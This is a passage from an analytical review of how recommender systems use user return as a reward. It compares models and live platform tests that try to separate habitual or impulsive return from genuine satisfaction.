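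The developer could have avoided the mistake by looking at each group separately. In the long run, arrivals equal departures, so a group's size is its number of new members per month divided by its monthly churn. For the first group, 500 / 0.111 gives about 4,500 users, and for the second, 500 / 0.211 gives about 2,370. In this model, the developer could predict the decline from a single month's test. A real platform would have to know which groups differ and have enough people in each to measure churn precisely.

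Ma's argument is theoretical and includes no data from a real platform. In Ma's setup, the misleading result appears only when the relative improvement for the badly served group is more than nine times the relative loss for the other group, as it is here (75% against 6.25%). Still, Ma questions whether even the live test of RLUR, which followed users for about 150 days, was long enough for the mix of users to settle.

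The same selection affects simulators fitted to established users, such as KuaiSim. Adding a rule for permanent departure wouldn't be enough, because estimating that rule requires records that include the people who left.

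## Models that separate impulsive, habitual and useful return

Users in the models of permanent departure mostly leave because a recommendation disappointed them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead describes a user who quits because her visits last too long, and compares her to a guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she hopes someone will move it out of reach.

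### Long sessions that are worth little

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which they call "system 1" and "system 2". The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. During a session, each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

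After each item, there is also a probability q that the user can still gain from continuing. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. Until then, each item is worth v on average. With every item she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

A session therefore has two parts. The user is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then watches another p/(1 − p) items on impulse alone:

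session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Here is what happens as the content gets more moreish, with invented values of q = 80%, v = 2 and W = 1:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 85% | none | a visit would be worth −0.7, so she stays away |

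As a platform raises p step by step, sessions double in length, and then the user stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the p that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero net value. They compare this to people who go "cold turkey", deleting their accounts after being among a platform's heaviest users. The platform can't predict this from session data, because sessions also get longer when the content improves.

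Impulse isn't always harmful in this model. Suppose more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so v = 2 + p. A platform that lengthens sessions by raising moreishness then helps the user up to about 55%, where she watches 6.2 items and gets her highest net value, 6.5. Sessions are longest at about 90%, where she watches 14.5 items and gets a net value of zero.

Long sessions can also mislead a platform even when no viewing is impulsive. If a series of rambling repair videos replaces one clear video, the man with the dripping tap has to watch more videos and gets less from each. The paper proves that whenever the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

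### When the number of visitors is informative

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. In one of their examples, W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the population, q is 50%, and v is 1 + 0.7p. The table follows from their formulas:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share of people who visit | Items per person, including those who stay away |
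|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 62% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4% | 0.2 |

A platform that measures only its visitors' sessions would choose 80% and lose nearly all its users. It could see the problem much earlier by also tracking the share of people who visit.

This works because the deliberate self decides about every visit and correctly predicts its value. People then come only when they expect to benefit, so retention would be a fairly good reward for a recommender. But the student who opens the app at every lift makes no such decision. Kleinberg and colleagues mention one exception themselves, which is that when a friend shares a video through another app, the user can start watching without having chosen to visit. They leave habit formation to future work.

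They also propose ways to detect impulsive viewing during a session. A prompt to take a break gives the deliberate self a chance to decide. A user who is watching only on impulse will leave, while one who still has something to gain will carry on, so many exits straight after a prompt suggest moreish content. Platforms could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay, which can be less than they did. In the first table, a user at 80% moreishness wants five items but watches nine.

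Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether such a user could correct the recommender herself. In the model, her deliberate self decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive self determines how long she stays with it. Suppose she listens to tempting music for 10 minutes when she starts it, and to the calm music she wants for working for 4. A recommender that maximizes listening time will recommend calm music only if she accepts tempting music less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 · 10 = 4.

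With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan.

### Two effects of a visit on later visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user visits only when a visit is worth it. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024), proposes a model in which good and bad visits change how often the user comes back. The paper proposes inferring what users find useful from when they return, instead of from clicks and watch time.

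They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this version each visit has two effects. One comes from impulse and fades quickly, and the other comes from usefulness and fades slowly. The expected number of visits per day at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)) ]

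where the sum runs over the times s of all earlier visits. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier visit triggered. The number a₁ is how many further visits one visit triggers through impulse, counted over all future time, and a₂ is the same for usefulness. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades, and the model requires β₁ to be larger.

Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw. A list of numbers describes each item, and the platform already has these lists. Each user has two unknown lists of the same kind, one for what tempts her and one for what she finds useful. In the experiments, a session's match with each list lies between −1 and 1, and

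a = (1 + match) / 4

So each visit triggers, on average, between 0 and 0.5 further visits through each effect. If the two effects summed to 1, every visit would on average trigger another, and visits would never settle at a stable rate. When the sum is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − a₁ − a₂). With a base rate of 0.3 and both effects at 0.25, the user makes 0.6 visits per unit of time, half of them triggered by earlier visits.

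### Why quick returns mostly reflect impulse

Suppose a session triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse and another 0.4 through usefulness. The impulsive effect decays at a rate of 2 per day, so it halves about every 8 hours. The useful effect decays at 0.1 per day and halves about every week. By a given time t, each effect has produced 0.4 · (1 − e^(−βt)) visits:

| Period after the session | Visits from impulse | Visits from usefulness |
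|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| First day | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| First 7 days | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First 30 days | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Seventh day only | less than 0.00001 | 0.02 |

Impulse and usefulness lead to the same total number of return visits. In the first day, however, impulse leads to about nine times as many, so a small increase in a₁ raises next-day retention about nine times as much as the same increase in a₂. As the period shortens, this factor approaches 20, the ratio of the two decay rates. A recommender trained with a reward for early returns, such as RLUR's, would therefore learn mainly to encourage impulsive visits.

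Impulse contributes twice as much as usefulness to seven-day retention if retention counts visits over the whole week, but almost nothing if it counts only visits on the seventh day.

These figures leave out the further visits that the extra visits trigger. If every session had only the impulsive effect, the whole chain of visits would fade at a rate of 1.2 per day instead of 2, so it would still matter little after a week.

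The decay rates in this example are invented, and Agarwal and colleagues don't estimate any from real users. But they draw a similar conclusion about daily active users, that a platform could raise the number by making every session so engaging that people keep returning on impulse. They describe this as an undesirable way to reach the goal.

### When the two effects can be told apart

A platform sees only the times of visits and the items in each session. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is enough to recover the user's two lists, the base rate and both decay rates. This makes the model identifiable, meaning that no two settings of its unknown numbers produce the same pattern of visits. They also show that maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, gets arbitrarily close to the true values as the data grow.

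The proof rests on the fact that a sum of two exponential curves with different decay rates can be split in only one way. With equal rates the curves have the same shape, and no amount of data could separate them. The other main conditions concern the sessions:

- The platform knows the numbers that describe each item, and the size of each effect depends on them in a simple, linear way.
- Over time, the sessions cover every direction in which items can differ. If a user never saw any sport, nobody could estimate her taste for it.
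- What the user sees at a given moment doesn't depend on when she visited before.
- There is at least one stretch of time in which she would see the same items whenever she arrived.

Under the researchers' third condition, sessions may vary randomly and may depend on the user's tastes, but not on her earlier visit times. Real recommenders routinely break this condition. Someone who opened the app an hour ago gets new videos because she has seen the old ones, and someone who has been away for a week may get the platform's most tempting videos. A platform could meet the condition for a small share of sessions by choosing their content at random, as the collectors of KuaiRand did for single videos.

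### Experiments on simulated visits

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from their own model, with one simulated user and 1,000 items, each described by ten numbers. The base rate was 0.3, and the decay rates were 4 for impulse and 1 for usefulness. Sessions contained one to six randomly chosen items.

The estimates improved with more data and with a larger gap between the decay rates. When both rates were 1, the error in the user's two lists was very high. It fell sharply as the impulsive rate rose and leveled off at about 4.

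The amount of data needed is a practical problem. In their test of decay rates, the researchers used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, all from the same simulated user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from users who behave very similarly, but people with similar visiting patterns may still come for different reasons.

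They then compared two ways of choosing the ten best items. One ranked items by estimated usefulness, and the other by the sum of usefulness and impulse, which stands for the engagement a platform normally optimizes. The usefulness ranking scored 0.5, the maximum on their scale. The engagement ranking reached 0.5 only while the user's two tastes agreed, and fell to almost half that as soon as the tastes conflicted slightly.

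That sudden fall comes largely from how the researchers built the catalog. Its items form ten clusters, one of which matches what the user finds useful and another of which matches what tempts her. When these two tastes conflict even slightly, the tempting cluster scores higher on engagement and the whole top ten switches to it. If the catalog had items with every possible mix of qualities, a mild conflict (a match of −0.2 between the two tastes) would lower the engagement ranking's score only to about 0.41.

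In another test, the catalog contained only useful and tempting items, in varying proportions. The engagement ranking did badly when useful items were rare and improved as they became more common. This also follows from the setup, because both kinds have the same engagement score before random noise is added, so the top ten contains them in roughly the same proportions as the catalog.

### Does only usefulness last?

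The mathematics separates a fast effect on visits from a slow one, but calling the slow one "usefulness" is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues justify it by arguing that people get bored with content that only tempts them, so its influence on their visits soon disappears. They also write that they "do not model long-term addictive behavior".

Suppose a drama series with cliffhangers gets a woman to open the app every evening. After a month she no longer enjoys it, but she still reaches for her phone when she sits down on the sofa. In the data, sessions with this series are followed by months of additional visits. The fast effect can't explain visits that continue for so long, so the estimation would attribute many of them to usefulness. A recommender that ranked by this estimate would then show her the series more often.

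The model would count a habit as usefulness mainly while recommendations are creating or strengthening it. If the woman had already opened the app every evening before the platform began recording, that steady habit would mostly raise her base rate μ, which the model does not attribute to any video.

The model can also make the opposite error and give a useful video a low value. The repair video solved the man's problem, and he didn't need the app for a month. Since a visit in this model can never make later visits less likely, a₂ can't be negative. The repair video would get a value near zero, as would a video that disgusted him.

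Slow changes in a person's life can also look like lasting effects of what they watched. A student on holiday visits often and watches a lot of travel videos, and both stop when term starts. The estimates may then show travel videos bringing her back for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and suggest letting the base rate vary over time. That would help with regular patterns such as weekends and holidays, but less with events in one person's life.

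They also acknowledge that they haven't tested the model on real users, and that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect it to point in the right direction on average, and cite two earlier works that found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention. Such a correlation would make the slow effect a better guide than clicks, but a large share of return could still be habitual.

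One way to check the label is to ask people. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) use explicit ratings to separate an item's lasting value (enrichment) from its immediate appeal (temptation). They assume that both affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings because people think more carefully when they rate.

Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the choice score and three quarters of the rating, with temptation making up the rest of each. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 then gets a choice score of 3.5 and a rating of 6.5. If we know both scores and the weights, we can work backwards to the 8 and the 2. In practice the researchers have to estimate these numbers from choices and ratings, and their estimates depend on ratings being more thoughtful than choices.

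Their recommender considers what the user would do otherwise, rather than just showing the most enriching items, because people may not watch them. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. For a student putting off studying for an exam, the best list may contain no tempting items or be empty. The method doesn't model return, but a platform could use ratings to test whether the videos with lasting effects on visits are also the ones people value.

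### Simulated users who form habits

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of a user who normally opens Instagram with a probability of 60% on any day. Once her interest passes a threshold, the paper calls her addicted and the probability rises to 90%, which cuts her mean return time from 1.7 days to 1.1. When competing apps in the example become more addictive, Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive too, and the user opens the app more often.

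Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate how such a user might learn. Their user makes decisions in two ways. The habitual way, which researchers call model-free, keeps a running score for each action and adjusts it after every reward. The planned way, called model-based, uses an internal map of which actions lead to which states, and works out the consequences in advance. The user combines the two scores:

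combined score = β · planned + (1 − β) · habitual

With β = 1 she only plans, and with β = 0 she acts purely on past rewards. (This β has nothing to do with the decay rates above.)

The habitual score can keep someone coming back even after the app stops being rewarding. Suppose opening the app used to give a reward of 1 and now gives −1, while staying away gives 0. After each visit, the habitual score moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. A purely habitual user opens the app seven more times before her score drops below zero. If her map is up to date, she stops after four visits when planning counts for a quarter, and immediately when she only plans.

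In the simulation, the user moves between four kinds of state: healthy, neutral, interacting with the recommender, and suffering aftereffects. Short use brings moderate rewards and little harm, while prolonged use risks serious aftereffects. The recommender is a bandit algorithm that gets a positive reward when the user accepts a suggestion. It gives recent responses more weight so it can follow changes in the user's behavior. In the most detailed version, the recommender chooses among four kinds of content.

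Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each setting and counted how many users learned the best way to behave. With more planning, more users learned it. When planning and habit had equal weight, users who made 50 planning updates per step instead of one also learned faster at first. The recommender identified which content users responded to, which the researchers say allows it to push them towards addictive behavior.

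They then made the healthy state invisible to the user by setting the probability of reaching it to zero. Many more users counted as addicted, in both the pure-habit and equal-mix settings. The researchers conclude that people with an imperfect understanding of their situation become more dependent on social media. But purely habitual users don't act on that understanding, so an error in it alone shouldn't affect them. The change may have altered the simulated world, in which case the result would be little evidence about the effects of misunderstanding.

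Bolis and colleagues also define addiction very broadly, as any failure to follow the best policy. That includes users who are still learning at the start of a run, and would include someone who used the app less than was good for her. The curves therefore partly show how quickly simulated users learn.

The paper is short and preliminary, and the researchers didn't fit the simulation to data from real people. They report no runs without the recommender, or with one rewarded for keeping users healthy, so we can't tell how much of the addiction the recommender caused. The simulated user also lacks the cues that psychologists consider central to habit. A few bad experiences would lower her habitual score, whereas the cinema visitors with strong habits kept eating popcorn they disliked.

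Still, this design could help test Agarwal and colleagues' method. A researcher could simulate years of visits from users who form habits that outlast their enjoyment, and then estimate the fast and slow effects from the visit times. Because the researcher would know what each session was worth to the user, they could easily see how much habit the method wrongly counts as usefulness.

### Habit within a single session

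The simulator in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, called AddictSim, uses real viewing records. It borrows from economics the idea that past consumption of an addictive good builds up a stock, which makes further consumption more rewarding. The researchers estimate

preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is a discounted total of earlier viewing in the session. The terms with a and b describe enjoyment that rises with viewing and then levels off. If w is positive, earlier viewing increases the appeal of watching more, and the researchers call this addiction.

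They found a positive average w in both datasets. Appeal rose for the first 6.7 minutes of viewing in one and 4.9 minutes in the other, then declined. People who rarely watched short videos had a w close to zero, and moderately frequent viewers had the highest w. The most frequent viewers had a lower w than the moderate ones, but appeal rose for longer.

A positive w can arise without addiction. A user who is in the mood for videos, or who likes that day's selection, watches more of both the earlier videos and the current one. The measure of preference also includes the share of the video the user watched, so viewing time appears on both sides of the equation. With the published settings, the printed formula for T gives each video a tenth of the weight of the one before, counting from the start of the session. T therefore depends almost entirely on the first video or two and barely builds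 up after that.

The researchers used the fitted equation to train a language model to predict how long a user will watch each video. On the larger dataset, its average error for a whole session was 11% lower than with the best alternative training method. They then reordered the videos to show more varied and less popular ones. The peak in appeal moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative.

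AddictSim concludes that variety reduces addictive behavior. In the simulators with a boredom rule, however, variety keeps users in the app longer. The reordering in AddictSim also favored unpopular videos, so its simulated users may have lost interest earlier because they liked the videos less.

AddictSim starts a new session after a gap of more than an hour and resets the stock to zero. The simulated user can get drawn in during a visit but never develops a habit of returning. The researchers still suggest that a platform could use the simulator to identify when adult users tire and schedule content to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout".

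## What data on real users show about return and satisfaction

KuaiSim's designers assumed that a better list brings people back sooner, and Agarwal and colleagues assumed that only useful content has a lasting effect on visits. Logs, surveys and experiments offer some evidence on both assumptions. They show that certain kinds of behavior precede more frequent visits, but they show much less about why people return, because most of the researchers did not ask them.

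### What precedes a return at Pinterest

Pinterest users save images called Pins, such as recipes or room designs, to their own collections. For *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, researchers at the company looked for behavior that comes before a lasting rise in visits. They picked users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded what these users did on a given day. About 4% of these users were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

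The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on hundreds of thousands of such cases. It distinguished future regulars from other users only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 on new data.

They measured each behavior in two ways. One compares the amount of an action with the user's own past. The other divides the action by the number of Pins she saw, then compares this rate with her usual one. Suppose a woman normally sees 100 Pins a day and clicks on 5. One day she sees 400 and clicks on 12. That is a lot of clicks for her, but her click rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The choice of measure changes several results:

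| Behavior on the day | Link with later regular use, by amount | Link with later regular use, by rate per Pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Engaging deeply with varied content | Positive | Positive |
| Engaging lightly with varied content | Positive | Negative |
| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Using several parts of the app | Positive | Negative |

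The researchers conclude that light browsing is a misleading signal, but the negative associations don't show that clicking puts people off. If people who scroll a lot are more likely to become regulars, any action that doesn't increase as fast as their scrolling will look harmful when divided by the number of Pins seen. Saving and exploring stay positive even after this division, which makes them more reliable predictors.

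This raises doubts about KuaiSim's return model, in which clicks and long views supply nearly all of the reward that brings users back. The Pinterest data give no reason to expect every extra click to make an early return more likely, although clicking on a Pin isn't the same as clicking on a video.

Saving may not cause returns either. For example, planning a wedding can lead a woman to save dozens of dresses, explore related ones and open the app several times a week until the wedding.

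Sessions were also longer among users who enlarged a Pin on the home feed. They averaged 7.36 further feed views, compared with 4.45 for users who were just on the home feed. Those who also saved the Pin averaged 7.80, only slightly more than those who enlarged it.

Longer sessions, in turn, were followed by earlier returns. The median return came about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, and about 2.7 hours sooner when the cutoff was 20 minutes. The pattern held at all nine cutoffs the researchers tried, from 2 to 38 minutes. They describe a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions, faster return and higher retention, but acknowledge that the evidence is "observational rather than causal".

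As with the Kuaishou logs, the chain could appear because regular users both stay longer and come back sooner. The differences are far too large to be chance (p below 10⁻⁴³), but they could still come from this difference between users. Comparing each person's long sessions with their own short ones would remove stable differences between people, but not the effect of days off work, which give someone time for a long session and another soon afterwards.

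### Pinterest's live tests

The researchers then changed the home feed's ranking to favor recommendations likely to lead to the promising behaviors. Each test covered 1.5% of traffic, and most ran for three to four weeks. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised weekly active users by 0.1% and time in the app by 0.10%. In a similar test on notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%.

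Another change penalized Pins that people enlarge and abandon almost immediately. The first version counted any view under one second as abandoned. The home feed's overall figures improved, which at first hid a loss among less regular users, the people most likely to leave. Longer measurement showed that their retention and engagement were falling. The researchers found that half a second was a better limit for this group. With separate limits for the two groups, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both, and time in the app rose by 0.35%.

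These were randomized tests, so the new rankings very probably caused the gains. But each ranking changed what people saw as well as how long they stayed, so the tests don't isolate the effect of a longer session on return. The researchers also didn't ask users whether they were more satisfied. Their closest evidence is that people hid and reported fewer Pins after the second version of the penalty. Their measure of "successful sessions" counts any visit with at least one action, such as a search or a save, so it measures activity rather than satisfaction.

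### Going back to saved items

Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence of value than opening an app, because the user returns to something she chose to keep. Researchers at Pinterest studied revisits to saved Pins in *Save, Revisit, Retain*. On the day after saving a Pin, 19.5% of users saw it again in their own collection and 7.7% tapped on it. By the ninth day, these shares had fallen to 8.7% and 1.6%.

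Users who revisited a Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. The researchers warn that the revisit may not have caused this, because people who are already more active may come back sooner. The same warning applies to the 2.2-hour gap in the other Pinterest study.

Pinterest trained its ranking model to favor Pins that people would save and revisit within a week. It tested the model from late April to late June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Tapped revisits within a week rose by 1.18% per user, time in the app by 0.39%, and active users by 0.10%.

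A reward for revisits favors pictures people like to look at repeatedly over instructions that work the first time. Someone with a dripping tap would save a repair guide, follow it once and never need it again. People often saved Pins about crafts, parenting and health but seldom revisited them. They saved fewer Pins about beauty, architecture and travel but revisited them more. In the live test, saves rose most in topics with a high predicted rate of saving and revisiting, such as beauty and architecture, and did worst in finance, health and quotes.

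### An experiment on habit formation

Logs can't show whether using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow. To find out, a researcher has to change how much people use the app and watch what happens afterwards. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this with about 2,000 American adults recruited in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

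The researchers offered a randomly chosen part of the sample $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, about a third of the original reduction. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original reduction.

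Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, which economists define as today's use raising tomorrow's demand. That definition is broader than the one psychologists use, a learned link between a cue and a response. Some participants may have lost the reflex of reaching for their phones, while others may have found something better to do in the evening. The experiment measured minutes of use, so it doesn't show whether people opened the apps less often or spent less time on each visit.

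To test self-control, a second treatment gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases, they could not override these limits immediately. Without being paid to use the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were content with their use would have had little reason to pay to restrict it.

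To estimate the long-run effect, Allcott and colleagues combined both treatments in an economic model. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. In the model, using the apps less today also weakens the desire to use them later, so the reduction grows until it levels off at 48 minutes a day. The researchers conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of use. Unlike the 22 minutes, which they measured directly, this figure depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to cost. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so it is too low if some remained.

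Participants predicted their own behavior fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and people correctly expected the bonus to have a lasting effect. But those who knew the bonus was coming barely cut back in advance, although starting early would have made the paid weeks easier. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a deliberate self decides about each visit, leaves out the possibility that people understand a habit but don't act on what they know.

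The effect varies widely between people around the average of 48 minutes. In a policy report also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that it is below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that treats every quick return alike would not distinguish between these groups.

The sample behind the 31% estimate was not representative, although weighting it to resemble the American population increased the estimate. The data also come from the start of the pandemic, before the rapid growth of short-video feeds, so the share could be quite different on an app like Kuaishou today. Allcott and colleagues still rely on this estimate in 2026. The newer experiments they cite mostly measure how people feel after using social media less. In a 2025 experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved an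 index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect. In forthcoming work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, Allcott and colleagues return to the 2020 data. Some participants in that study could override a limit at once, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or could not override it at all. If temptation passes quickly, even a short wait should help people keep to their plans.

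### Watching what one doesn't want

People can also spend time on a video they don't want to see. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou and colleagues use "tolerance" to describe when someone starts a video out of curiosity, realizes it doesn't interest them and keeps watching for a while. They ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses.

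In the second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time after spending a long while on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. The 70% figure is based on predictions about a hypothetical situation, and the question practically suggests leaving. If the other 30% predicted their own behavior correctly, they would keep returning to a service that regularly disappoints them.

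Zou and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in logs from Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. On Taobao, people who often clicked on a product without buying or saving it in one week were more likely to click less in the next. But the measures of tolerance and activity both count clicks, so someone with many such clicks has probably had an unusually busy week, and her activity would tend to fall afterwards whether or not she was disappointed. On Kuaishou, people who watched a smaller share of each video also became less active. Watching less of each video may have let them get through more videos in the first week, which again makes a fall likely.

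Their live tests are better evidence. On a Chinese video platform, the recommender had previously learned from every click as a sign of interest. The researchers changed this for clicks after which the user watched a smaller share of the video than she usually did. In two tests, such a click counted as a sign of disinterest, and in the other two as a weak sign of interest. Each test ran for seven days in 2024 with 80,000 users in the experimental group:

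| Test | Click with little watching counts as | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Disinterest | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Group 2 | Disinterest | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Group 3 | Weak interest | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Group 4 | Weak interest | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Zou and colleagues report daily results but no confidence intervals. Retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days. The average gain was about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.9% if we treat the days as independent. No single group's gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. Some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

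In three of the four tests, people came back slightly more often while spending less time on the platform, the opposite of what you'd expect if long sessions brought people back. The researchers think the shorter visits contained less wasted time, which is plausible given what they changed. Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins had a similar purpose but made people stay longer, so removing disappointing items doesn't always shorten visits. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure satisfaction or regret.

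### The evidence for "habit, compulsion"

Zou and colleagues write that people may return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, and they cite two earlier works in support. One is DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), which is about Twitter users' theories of its algorithm and their resistance to a change in it.

In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app to name the three things that made them feel most in control of their time there and the three that made them feel least in control. Recommendations and autoplay mainly reduced the feeling of control, while search and playlists supported it. This supports the claim that people can use a recommender without feeling that they chose to. The study didn't measure how often users came back or why.

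In design sessions with 13 users, Lukoff and colleagues found that people wanted more control when they had a definite purpose, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to let the app take over when they wanted to relax. One survey participant also valued notifications about new videos because they removed the need to keep checking for them, so a feature this person found useful led to fewer visits.

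### Studies that measure both return and satisfaction

Few studies of video recommenders measure return and satisfaction in the same people, which is the direct way to compare them. In a live test at Kuaishou, Li and colleagues found that satisfied questionnaire answers and seven-day retention both rose, but they reported these as averages over whole groups and not whether the people who said they were satisfied were the ones who came back. Kuaishou could check this by comparing the return times of satisfied and dissatisfied respondents with similar past activity. If the two groups returned equally soon, return would be a poor measure of satisfaction on that platform.

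Studies of other software give some idea of what to expect. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which examined whether users of Meta's AI assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who reacted to answers with a heart or a thumbs-up were more likely to be active, and those who gave a thumbs-down were less likely. The analysis accounts for how many prompts people wrote on the first day, so the link isn't just due to heavy users reacting more and staying longer.

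The link between satisfaction and return can be weak, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimates how developers felt about an AI coding tool from the wording of their prompts. This estimate had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they returned, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation. Developers who stayed away had more often sounded negative, while those who came back mostly sounded neutral. Bad experiences may therefore drive people away even if good experiences are not the main reason others stay. Software that estimates sentiment from prompts also makes mistakes, which would weaken the correlation.

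Satisfied people may not return. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for research on policy and development, 72% of 100 people in a pop-up survey were satisfied and would recommend it, but only 26.6% of all users had more than one session. The survey reached only people who were then using the tool, so it probably overstates satisfaction. Even so, many users may have found the answer they needed on their first visit. The study also treats return as a sign of satisfaction, which would count these users as failures.

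Some live tests use complaints instead of a questionnaire to measure satisfaction. *SERM* (2026) describes a new model for judging which search results are relevant. In its live test, negative feedback from users fell by 1.2% and 14-day retention rose by 0.036%, both statistically significant. Better results evidently can bring people back, but retention changed much less than complaints did, so a team that looked only at retention could easily have missed the improvement.

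### Two readings of a return

There is a serious case for treating return as evidence of value. Using an app takes time, and people who keep coming back presumably get something for it. Changes that should improve the experience, such as better search results or fewer disappointing videos, have raised retention in randomized tests. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single social media platform is worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users. They estimate the loss from self-control problems across social media at about $20 billion. Someone can use an app more than she would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

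Equally direct evidence supports the other reading. Use stays lower after a temporary reduction, and many people will pay for limits on their own behavior. The same experiment thus suggests that earlier visits can lead to later ones and that people would rather have spent some of their time elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit alone isn't proof of harm, because it can also reflect learning that benefits the user. Habit becomes a problem when it amplifies use that a person had planned to avoid.

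Some returns fit neither reading. A student may open an app mainly because all her friends are on it and she would miss out if she left. Allcott and colleagues cite Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that users' gains from social media become losses once the costs to people who stay off it are included. So a person can have good reason to return every day while wishing the platform didn't exist.

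Regulators have begun to act on the second reading. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 prohibits platforms from showing users under 18 algorithmically selected feeds without parental consent. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. Rules of this kind need a way to tell addictive features from ones that people simply enjoy, since both increase use.

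Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing engaging features from addictive ones by what people would choose in advance. Users who know about a feature will want to allow themselves more time with the app if it is merely engaging, and to restrict their future use if it is addictive. A platform could apply this to a recommender trained on return times by testing it live against the current one and offering both groups the same optional time limits. If the new recommender brought people back sooner and more of them also asked for limits, the extra visits would probably not indicate satisfaction.

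## How the mechanisms score habit and satisfaction

People return to an app because it is useful to them and because they are in the habit of opening it. Few of the models described so far can represent both reasons. The table compares the models. In the rows marked "live", real users decide when to leave and return, and the platform doesn't observe why.

| Model | What ends a session | What sets return time | Leaving for good | Habit variable | What stands for satisfaction | What earns reward |
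|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
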